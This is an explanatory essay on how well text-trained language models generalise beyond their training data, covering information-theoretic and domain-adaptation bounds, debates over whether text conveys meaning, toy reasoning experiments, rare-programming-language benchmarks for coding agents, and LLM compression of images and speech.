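# How far text-trained models generalise beyond text: evidence on transfer across modalities and outside the training distribution

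## What it means for training data to bound a model

A language model, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, including books, web pages and computer code. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the world from text alone. Some hold that text records only a small part of what people know and loses detail, while others hold that enough text captures most of it, including a good deal about how things look. If the second group is right, developers could produce broad competence by scaling up one kind of training; otherwise, they may need separate data for each new kind of task.

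Both camps discuss the limits that training data place on a model, but they often mean different things by "limit". It may refer to the information the model contains, what can be proved about its errors, or how well it performs in tests on unfamiliar material. A model can perform well in such tests without any mathematical guarantee about its errors.

### Basic terms

A text-trained model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is usually a word or part of a word. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A phone keyboard performs the same prediction task on a small scale when it suggests "birthday" after "happy".

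Learning to predict text teaches a network more than stock phrases, according to *AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay by the philosopher Jacob Browning and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who are mostly sceptical of these models. They argue that a question has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that regularly predicts the right one has had to acquire some skill at word problems, logic puzzles or explaining jokes.

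This broad first stage is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

A modality is a type of data, such as text, images, audio or video. A written recipe and a film of someone cooking it present the same dish in two modalities. Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of data has on performance with another. It can help, as when a pianist takes up the organ, or hurt, as when a British driver in France drifts to the left side of the road.

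The training distribution gives the probability of each kind of data in a model's training set. Test data that are rare or absent there are out of distribution. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) formalise the difference between rare and absent data using a distribution's support, which is everything with a probability above zero. In a density shift, training and test data share a support and only the frequencies change. In a support shift, the test data come from outside the training support. A cook from a trattoria that sold one risotto a month would face a density shift at a restaurant where half the orders are risotto, and a support shift at a sushi counter if they had never handled raw fish.

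Whether an item lies inside the support depends on how one sorts items into kinds. Almost every long sentence is new as an exact string of words. Voigt and colleagues, who work with small computer programs, measure distance by both structure and behaviour, and a program can be novel in its structure but ordinary in its behaviour, or the reverse. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, estimate rarity from public code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a joke language whose programs read like stage plays. Because Shakespeare code is rare but not absent, a test in that language is probably an extreme density shift for a model trained on the public web, though only the developer could confirm this.

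### Information

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives the firmest of the limits. Let W stand for the state of the world, T for the training text and M for the finished model. If the world influences the model only through the text, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Computation can rearrange or lose what the text contains about the world. It cannot add to it.

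The architecture and training procedure also carry information about the world, because people who know something about the world designed them. An image network, for example, may have a built-in assumption that a cup looks much the same anywhere in a picture. If D stands for all such design choices, the ceiling becomes I(W; T, D). Reward signals are also input. When a program runs a model's code and scores the result, the score carries information that no document contained.

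Suppose the only facts ever written about a harbour town are that it has two piers, a white lighthouse and a fish market north of the church. The lighthouse could stand on the longer pier or the shorter one, and the text would be the same. A model trained on that text would also be the same in either case, and making it larger would not help it determine where the lighthouse is. Text can also leave out general facts, such as exactly how soft sponges are, because people would still call them soft if they were slightly softer.

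The inequality does not show how much information is lost in practice. The loss may be small if text determines how things relate to one another and leaves open only how they connect to the world. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, compares this to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. In her group's experiments, after seeing a few examples linking words to actual colours, the largest language models named other colours well above chance, though far from perfectly.

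The inequality also concerns the finished weights, and a user can supply new information afterwards, such as a photograph of the harbour that settles the question of the lighthouse. A model trained only on text might still process that photograph well if it received the picture in a usable form and the skills it learned on text carried over. Conversely, a body of text may contain a fact that training fails to extract, just as a reader can have both a coded letter and its key and still fail to decode the message.

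### Guarantees

Next-token training reduces a quantity known as cross-entropy. For a given context, let p be the probabilities of the next token in the training distribution and q the probabilities that the model assigns. Then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the next token is even for a perfect predictor, and no training can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the loss added by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the training text continues "the cat slept on the" with "sofa" half the time and with "floor" or "bed" a quarter of the time each. The entropy is then 1.5 bits. A model that assigns probability 1/4 to "sofa", 1/4 to "floor" and 1/2 to "bed" has a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits, and training can remove the extra 0.25 bits.

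The full training loss averages this over all contexts c, with each context weighted by its frequency:

loss = Σ p(c) × [entropy in c + KL divergence in c].

The loss weights the model's divergence in each context by p(c). A context that never occurs has weight zero, so the model's predictions there don't affect the loss, and two models with the same perfect loss may disagree there completely. A rare context has a tiny weight. If one context in a thousand is of some rare kind and the model's loss is 5 bits higher than necessary on each, its average loss rises by 0.005 bits, which a developer would hardly notice. On a test where half the contexts are of that kind, the same fault raises the average loss by 2.5 bits. With a perfect fit, a density shift would do no harm, since the divergence would be zero in every context that occurs in training, but predictions under a support shift would still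 be unconstrained.

Unconstrained predictions are not random, because one set of weights produces all of a model's predictions, and adjusting those weights for familiar contexts also changes the model's output in unfamiliar ones. Whether the change helps depends on the architecture, on which solutions the training procedure tends to reach, and on what the familiar and unfamiliar contexts have in common, none of which the decomposition specifies.

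Learning theorists have asked what one can promise anyway. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that give one of two answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that trains on the mail of existing users, the source, and then has to serve a new user, the target. For every classifier in the family under study they proved that

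target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The divergence d runs from 0 to 2. To find it, one looks for the pair of classifiers in the family whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target, and doubles the change. The joint-error term λ takes the single classifier that does best on both together and adds its two error rates. It is large when no one rule suits everybody, for instance because the new user wants the newsletters that the others treat as spam. (An estimate of d from a finite sample brings in one more term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

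In a made-up example, the filter misjudges 2% of the existing users' mail, and d is 0.3. The best joint rule misjudges 1% of the existing users' mail and 3% of the new user's, so λ is 4%. The filter and the joint rule can disagree on at most 3% of the existing users' mail, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. On the new user's mail, they can disagree at most 15 percentage points more often (half of d), or 18% of the time. The filter errs there only where it disagrees with the joint rule or where the joint rule is wrong, so its error is at most 18% plus 3%, or 21%. This equals the formula's 2 + 15 + 4, and the same reasoning outlines the proof.

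The 21% is an upper bound on the error, and it may be a loose one. The filter could misjudge only 3% of the new user's mail without contradicting the theorem. If the family includes classifiers that can tell source from target almost perfectly, as would be easy with emails and photographs, d can approach 2. The bound then allows an error of 100%, which makes it useless because no classifier can do worse. This means that the theorem gives no useful guarantee in such cases, not that a model must fail far from its training data. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, because they choose among many thousands of tokens.

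*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, without labelled examples from the target, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless the source and target distributions are similar and some single rule does well on both. Neither condition is enough alone, even if every item keeps the same correct label. In one of the paper's constructions, source points and target points alternate closely along a line. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1, and the learner may only choose a cut-off, with one label on each side. The two sets are almost indistinguishable by position, and each has a perfect cut-off, but the one that is perfect for the source is wrong about nearly every target point. The paper nevertheless opens by remarking that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.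 Presumably real data seldom alternate like the points on that line, but that is an empirical matter that no theorem establishes.

### Observed performance

A high test score demonstrates generalisation only if the test items were unfamiliar to the model, which is hard to establish. Voigt and colleagues cite evidence that popular programming benchmarks overlap heavily with training data. To avoid this problem, they enumerated millions of small arithmetic programs and trained models from scratch on a chosen part of them, so they knew how far each test item lay from the training set. This gave them certainty but made the test less realistic. Sharma and Chopra gave up some certainty for realism by testing commercial models on rare languages, with only a rough estimate of how rare the languages were.

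The cause of a score is also open to argument. Pavlick insists on an old distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence, since a system may pass a test by a shortcut or fail it despite having the right internal mechanisms. She would rather researchers inspect those mechanisms. Much of that work compares how text models and image models encode the same things, and some of it tests the hypothesis that models of different modalities converge on one representation of the world. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) disputes that hypothesis.

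### The dispute over text

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however large its corpus. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. A corpus contains only the expressions, so in their view a learner cannot recover the relation from it. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their replies, and eventually impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but it cannot help when the other speaker is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with the object.

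The argument is strong for text that contains no trace of anything outside itself, but real text is full of such traces. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of a programming language from public code if it could recognise the tests that state which output a program should give for which input. Their prediction about performance has held up less well. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but later models give usable advice. A defender of the argument can answer that these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus had only the islanders' conversations. That is fair, but it makes the argument depend on which text a learner has, when the original claim was about what text can never teach.

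Bender and Koller also wrote that if a system learned to translate accurately from separate, unpaired texts in two languages, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or perhaps show that translation does not require understanding. If that second answer is always available, success at a task cannot refute their thesis, and the remaining dispute is about the word "meaning". Pavlick contests their definition of it. Many philosophers locate a word's meaning chiefly in its role in thought and inference, and even those who tie it to things in the world allow people to inherit the tie from others. Pavlick's readers, for example, can refer to her grandmother without having met her. A model trained on human writing might inherit the tie in the same way. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replies that such borrowed grounding depends on somebody's direct contact with the world through senses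 and movement. He denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but in *Language writ large* (2025) he is equally firm that nobody understands how it does so much without that contact, so his position is compatible with very high scores.

Browning and LeCun argue that language itself limits what a text-trained model can understand, because every way of representing things compresses them. Language keeps discrete objects and relations but loses irregular shapes, motion and the brushwork of a painting. Pictures have the opposite weakness, since nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly". They also argue that readers understand sentences by drawing on a shared non-verbal grasp of the world, which a text-only system lacks, so its understanding stays shallow even where it is genuine. They conclude that such a system could train "until the heat death of the universe" without coming close to what people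 can do. Some of their evidence is out of date. They described models that could explain long division but not perform it, and that could process only about a paragraph at a time, and neither is true of current models. The point about compression does not depend on those examples. LeCun has not softened his position. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him telling an audience that large language models are not the future of AI.

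Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, put the opposing view in March 2023. In an interview transcribed by Thompson as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and argued that to predict it really well, a network has to represent the process that produced it. His example was a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is", where reliably predicting the next word requires following the plot. He also argued that text-only networks place red nearer to orange than to blue, even though colour seems to require sight, because visual facts gradually make their way into writing. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs sight as well, while a network can train on trillions of words. Sutskever agreed that images teach things text does not capture, but he rejected a sharp line between what can and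 cannot be learned from text, proposing "more of an exchange rate" between text and vision.

Bender and Koller also describe language as a projection, in their case of speakers' intents, but draw the opposite conclusion. Shadows cast from many angles reveal much of a solid's shape but never its colour. The data-processing inequality caps the total information without identifying which facts can be recovered, like shape, and which are lost, like colour, so it is consistent with either outcome. The detective novel example shows that perfect prediction would require following the plot, but not that training achieves perfect prediction or that the skill carries over to material unlike novels. Sutskever has since grown more doubtful that such skills carry over. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as the world projected onto text, but said that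 models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Questions to put to each case

Experiments on text-trained models differ so much in design that their results are easy to misread. It helps to check first what the model was trained on. A text-only model was trained on no other modality, though its text may well include image captions and tables of colour values. Many recent models were also trained on images and sound from an early stage, so their successes are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

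Researchers usually give a language model pictures by attaching a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers that other networks can use. The combined model, once trained to take images as well as text, is called a vision-language model. The encoder adds knowledge from its own training. Pavlick describes an experiment in which her group fed encoded images to a text-only language model through a simple linear map. The captions were surprisingly detailed when the encoder had been trained on images and language together. When it had been trained without any language, the captions were right in general but described a tennis racket as a baseball bat.

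It also matters which networks were frozen, meaning that their weights stayed fixed while other parts trained. If the language model was frozen, the images did not change it, so whatever it contributes comes from its earlier training. If everything trained together, it is much harder to tell whether an ability came from the earlier training or from the images.

Finally, studies differ in what they measure. Some score a model's answers, and others examine its representations, the lists of numbers it uses internally to encode inputs. Similar representations do not guarantee correct answers. Among studies that score answers, some mainly test perception (reading facts off an input) and others reasoning (combining facts to reach an answer). A model that cannot read a clock in a photograph may still work out when a train leaves if someone types in the time.

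## Text tasks built to lie outside the training data

The cleanest tests of unfamiliar text use small invented languages, because the experimenters choose exactly what the model sees in training.

### Letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a language, DataAlchemy, to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They suspected that models mostly reproduce the kinds of chain found in their training data, although many people take the steps as a sign that the model is working the problem out. If they were right, accuracy should fall as test items move away from the training data.

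A DataAlchemy item is a short string of letters followed by instructions. The instruction F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with the instructions F1 F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. Under the strictest score, an item is correct only if the whole chain matches, including both the intermediate step and the answer.

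When the test used the same pairs of instructions as training, the models got 100% of the chains right. When it used a new pair made from familiar instructions, they got 0.01% right. When one or both instructions were new, they got none right.

The zeros for new instructions don't prove much, because a model trained only on F1 had no data from which to learn what F2 means. The 0.01% is more interesting, because those models were trained on both instructions, in three of the four possible pairs, and still failed on the fourth. For example, applying F1 twice to APPL should give NCCY and then APPL again. The models wrote the first step correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to copying the nearest familiar pattern, F1 followed by F2. The rare successes were accidents. F1 and F2 both turn the string ANAN into NANA, so using the wrong one still gives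 the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which is roughly the size of the score.

The opposite also happened. Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 always gave the right answer but always got the intermediate step wrong. These two instructions produce the same final string in either order, so applying them in the trained order still gave the right answer. When the experimenters replaced F1 with an instruction that reverses the string, the order did matter, and accuracy was 0% for both the intermediate steps and the answers.

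Models trained only on four-letter strings also got no chains right for strings of two, three, five or six letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. But when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that lengths varied, the models did better on other lengths. About 15 new examples in every 100,000 were enough for the models to learn an unfamiliar pair of instructions quickly.

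Results from tiny models trained on toy data may not apply to large ones. The smallest of these models had 62,000 parameters (adjustable weights). Memorising three routines would be enough to fit the training data perfectly, so training put little pressure on the models to learn that an instruction means the same thing wherever it appears. A model trained on much of the web is exposed to thousands of operations in a vast number of combinations.

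Zhao and colleagues replied by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B-Instruct (14 billion). Both fine-tuned models scored 100% on pairs of instructions they had seen in training, but on new pairs of the same instructions LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step items, both scored close to zero on items with one or three steps. Corrupting 5% of the prompt cut LLaMA's score from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen's to about 10%.

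That answers part of the objection, since size and broad pretraining clearly did not make up for narrow fine-tuning. It doesn't settle how well such models reason when they can draw on their broad training. The large models gave random answers to these puzzles before fine-tuning, so anything they learned about F1 and F2 came from the same narrow set of examples. The paper's mathematics doesn't settle the question either. One theorem gives an upper bound on error that grows with the distance between training and test data. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it allows for failure but doesn't predict it. Another theorem concludes that success falls exponentially with novelty, but its proof assumes most of that conclusion by having each new ingredient independently multiply the chance of success by a factor below one.

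### Variety in the training data

If narrow training is the problem, more varied training data should help, even when the amount stays the same. Voigt and colleagues tested this with their arithmetic programs. Their models received 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden formula and had to write the formula. There were about 7 million formulas, each combining up to six operations, such as addition, division or sine.

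The experimenters drew three training sets of a million formulas each. One set covers the formulas' structures evenly, so unusual arrangements of operations are well represented. Another evenly covers their behaviours, meaning the shapes of their curves, and the third covers both evenly. All three sets came from the same pool of formulas, so moving between them is a density shift. The table gives the share of formulas that each model got right at the first attempt.

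| Training set spread over | Test spread over both | Test spread over behaviours | Test spread over structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise the benefit of diverse sampling as a rise from about 10% to about 19%. That is the difference between the bottom two rows outside the middle column, and it compares diverse sampling with the weakest alternative. Against the model trained on varied structures, the gain is between 1 and 6 points. Diverse sampling made performance steadier across tests, but the model that specialised in behaviours did much better on the behaviour test, at 30.5%.

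A second experiment tested the models under a support shift, training them on the central 80% of the universe and testing them on the outer 20%. With a split by behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% on both parts. With a split by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% on the central part to 13.0% on the outer part, a relative drop of about 30%. The models had more trouble writing unfamiliar kinds of formula than finding familiar kinds to fit unfamiliar curves.

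This decline is much gentler than the one in DataAlchemy, perhaps because the outer formulas still used the same nine operations and the models had trained on a million examples of how those operations combine. Larger models did better on every test, but each further equal gain required multiplying the computing power, and the gap for new structures did not close. On the shifted tests, the formulas the models solved were also closer to a training example than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models interpolate between remembered cases. The pattern is suggestive, but formulas far from everything else may also be harder in themselves. The models were small, with at most eight layers, and wrote their formulas without intermediate reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems.

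Accuracy alone cannot show whether varied data taught a model a rule or just gave it more cases to remember. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked inside the network to find out. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 to complete sequences of five arbitrary tokens with a sixth. With words in place of the tokens, one sequence might be "dog cup cup hat pen". The first three words follow the pattern ABB, so the answer is "pen", which completes "hat pen pen". If the sequence began "dog cup dog", the pattern would be ABA and the answer "hat".

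A model can solve these items with a general rule, by checking whether the third word repeats the first or the second, or with learned associations with particular words. To distinguish between these, Li and Webb recorded the network's average internal activity at the third word for each pattern. Then, for a new ABA item, they subtracted the ABA average from the network's activity and added the ABB average, without changing the words. If the network encodes the pattern separately from the words, its answer should change to the one ABB requires.

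The answer never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 words, flipped 5% of the time with 100 words, and flipped almost always with 500 or more. Adding patterns had the same effect as adding words. With 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

The reversed-role test checks the same thing using only the model's answers. During training, Li and Webb gave some words a fixed role. For example, "dog" and "hat" appeared only as A, and "cup" and "pen" only as B. A model could then learn a shortcut: if the third word is an A word, repeat the fourth word, and otherwise repeat the fifth. On "dog cup dog hat pen" this correctly gives "hat". At test time they swapped the roles, in items such as "cup dog cup pen hat". The pattern is still ABA, so a model that compares the words with one another correctly answers "pen", but the shortcut treats "cup" as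 a B word and gives "hat".

When the vocabulary had only 100 words and every word had a fixed role, the models did well on ordinary items but failed the reversed ones. With larger vocabularies they passed both tests, even when every word kept a single role throughout training. Memorising each word's role would have worked just as well on the larger training sets, but it was presumably harder to learn, because the model would have had to memorise thousands of roles instead of learning one comparison that worked for every word.

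Models trained with a vocabulary of only 50 or 100 words could still learn the rule, but they took longer. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had become accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. The design of the network mattered less than the data. A simpler network without attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, also learned the rule, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

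These results come from small models doing one kind of puzzle, though a second task, matching names to attributes, gave similar results. They still suggest another explanation for the failures in DataAlchemy. Its models were trained on many letter strings but only two instructions and at most three pairs of them. The training data therefore varied little in the respect that the test changed, and the failures may come from that more than from anything inherent in chain-of-thought reasoning.

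### New tasks from familiar steps

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on chains built from five operations, such as reversing, rotating or duplicating a string of symbols. The setup resembles a richer version of DataAlchemy. After training only on three-step chains, the model scored 99% on new three-step problems, 96% at five steps, 89% at seven and 79% at nine. Without written intermediate steps, it scored 76% at three steps and 5% at nine.

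Liang and colleagues also kept one operation out of every multi-step training chain, so the model was trained on it only in isolation. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. In DataAlchemy, a larger model from the same family had scored 0.01% on new combinations of familiar instructions. The two experiments differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the contrast. Liang and colleagues used a wider range of operations and had the model restate the current string and the remaining operations at every step. Without the restatement, average accuracy at seven steps dropped from 85% to 68%.

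Their main contribution is a theorem about when such composition has to work. Suppose a model has learned to translate English words into French and French words into German, and has never met an English word paired with a German one. Asked for the German for "bread", it can write "pain" and then "Brot". The theorem bounds its loss on the new task by its losses on the familiar steps:

final loss ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T).

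Here T is the number of steps, L₁ to L_T are the average losses on each step, k is the number of tokens written per step, and B is a cap on the loss for any one token.

The proof is easiest to follow with one token per step and made-up losses of 0.01 for English to French and 0.02 for French to German, in natural logarithms. The model always outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that item was at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means mistakes on at most 0.01/0.69 of the items, or 1.4%, and a loss of 0.02 means mistakes on at most 2.9%. The German word can only be wrong if at least one of the two steps was wrong, so the model mistranslates at most 4.3% of the words. Since each mistake adds at most B to the total loss, limiting the number of mistakes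 also limits the loss.

The bound grows with the number of steps because each step can add error. Liang and colleagues construct a case in which the final error grows in proportion to the sum, so the bound cannot be improved on that point in general. They also show that the error due to limited examples grows only with the square root of the number of steps, because one model learns all the steps and applies what it learns across them.

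The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The steps must be familiar in the form in which they come up. The French words that the first step produces have to be distributed like the French words on which the model practised German. If they are not, the bound gains a penalty for each step, which plays much the same part as the divergence d in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues.
- What the model has written must contain everything that the next step needs. French uses "avocat" for both a lawyer and an avocado, so a model that has written only that word can no longer tell which German word to choose.
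- Someone must have settled the route in advance. The theorem covers a model that goes through French, and leaves open how a model would discover that French is a useful stop.

The theory also covers only supervised training on worked steps, and leaves out reinforcement learning and search, which developers of reasoning models use heavily.

The experiments cast some doubt on the assumption that each step is familiar. After training on single steps alone, the model got 92% of three-step problems right. If each step had stayed equally reliable, it would have got about 77% of nine-step problems right, but it got only 22%. Individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains, presumably because long lists of remaining operations were unfamiliar. The same explanation fits DataAlchemy. To a person, applying F1 to NCCY is the same step whatever came before it, but the models had never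 applied F1 straight after another F1, and for them it was evidently a different step. Under the theorem, then, generalisation still depends on the variety of the training data, but at the level of single steps rather than whole tasks.

### Obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench tests commercial models on five rare programming languages that hardly anyone has a commercial reason to teach a model. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that execution can travel through in any direction. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds programs entirely out of functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as stage plays.

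The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing run of values in a list, and each can be solved in any of the languages. A program passes only if it gives the right output on all six tests. The strongest of the five models that Sharma and Chopra tested solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, with full documentation in the prompt, the best score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem in these languages above the easiest of four difficulty levels, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

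In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually wrote programs that ran, and often took the right general approach, but got details wrong, such as moving the pointer one cell too far. In Whitespace and Unlambda, most attempts weren't valid programs. On the project's website in March 2026, Sharma and Chopra presented the results as evidence that models write code from memory and lack genuine programming ability. Even coding agents, which can run programs and correct them, did only about twice as well as the models alone in those results, and the best agent reached 13.8% in Brainfuck.

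A test three months later gave very different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could keep files, run programs any number of times and submit three attempts at each problem. The original test had also included two of these models, and their scores from it, given below, are their best under any of five ways of prompting.

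| Language | GPT-5.4, original test | GPT-5.4, as an agent | Kimi K2.5, original test | Kimi K2.5, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. Among the models that were new to the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects, the same six agents scored within 7 points of each other.

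In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents solved problems largely by writing Python programs that printed the Brainfuck or Befunge code, instead of writing it directly. They then ran the printed code to check it. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse the same code for each addition, so it no longer had to track the pointer itself. Nobody had suggested this method to the agents. When Sharma and colleagues forbade it, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

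Those 29 problems are still far more than the 5 the same model solved in the original test, so being able to run code and try again helped a great deal even without Python. The improvement also suggests that the languages' rarity was only part of the difficulty. Their designers made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and a human programmer who had to write Brainfuck without running it would do badly too. The original gap between 100% and 11% therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the languages are and how hard they are to use, and the benchmark cannot fully separate the two.

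The agents' success is best understood as composition. Planning an algorithm, writing Python and reading error messages are all familiar steps, and the strong agents combined them to solve problems in a language they could barely write directly. Liang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the right combination is found. Knowing about it was not enough for Sonnet, which solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems both before and after Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in words. When they also gave Sonnet a small library of working Python helpers, with no solutions to any of the problems, it solved 64, as many as Opus. With the same library, Haiku went from 4 to 7.

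## Text-trained models applied to raw images and audio

Pixels and sound samples are much less like ordinary writing than an obscure programming language is, but computers store all of them as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. A researcher can therefore give a photograph to a text-only model, without a vision encoder, by turning each byte into a character. The resulting text looks like gibberish, but researchers can still measure how well the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. They usually report this as a compression rate.

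### Compression as a measure of prediction

Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits while letting a receiver rebuild it exactly. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, can do this using any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol. It encodes the whole file as a single number between 0 and 1, and each symbol narrows the range in which that number lies.

In a made-up image, every pixel is black, grey or white. For the first pixel, a model assigns probability 1/2 to black and 1/4 each to grey and white. The coder divides the range from 0 to 1 in the same proportions, so black gets 0 to 0.5, grey gets 0.5 to 0.75 and white gets 0.75 to 1. The first pixel is white, so the coder keeps 0.75 to 1. The model then raises the probability of white to 1/2 and assigns 1/4 each to black and grey. The coder divides the remaining range in these proportions, and a second white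 pixel narrows it to 0.875 to 1. Every binary fraction that starts with 0.111 lies in that range, so the three bits 111 encode both pixels. If the second pixel had been black, which had a lower probability, the range would have narrowed to 0.75 to 0.8125, and the code would have needed four bits, 1100.

The receiver runs the same model, divides the range in the same way, and checks which part contains the number. The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the symbols that actually occurred, and each halving of the width costs one bit. The length of the code is therefore

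bits ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

with less than two bits of overhead for the whole file. This is the cross-entropy that next-token training reduces, added up over a new file, and on average the KL divergence is the part of it that better predictions could remove. A smaller file therefore means better predictions, and researchers can work out its size from the model's loss without running the coder.

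A model that gives all 256 byte values the same probability uses 8 bits per byte, so the compressed file is 100% of its original size. A rate below 100% means that the model's predictions beat uniform guessing. A model that consistently gives high probability to the wrong bytes makes the file larger.

### Large text models on pixels and sound

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on web pages, books and code. The test data included a gigabyte of small greyscale patches cut from photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a gigabyte of speech from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. The models received 2,048 bytes at a time and had no memory of earlier chunks. Because the models could reliably read only 128 different characters, the experimenters halved each byte's value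 before turning it into a character and stored the lost bit separately.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, not counting the size of the models. PNG is an image format, FLAC is an audio format, and gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors. Delétang and colleagues ran these four on both whole files and short chunks, and the table shows the better of the two results.

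| Compressor | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 68.6% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The totals that include model size agree with the table. With either set of figures, the model beats PNG on images and FLAC on speech.

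At 2 bytes per parameter, the model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. Adding 0.48 GB of compressed images gives 140.48 GB to transmit 1 GB of data, or 14,048% of the original size. The model saves about 0.105 GB per gigabyte compared with PNG, so it would need to compress roughly 1,300 GB of such images to break even.

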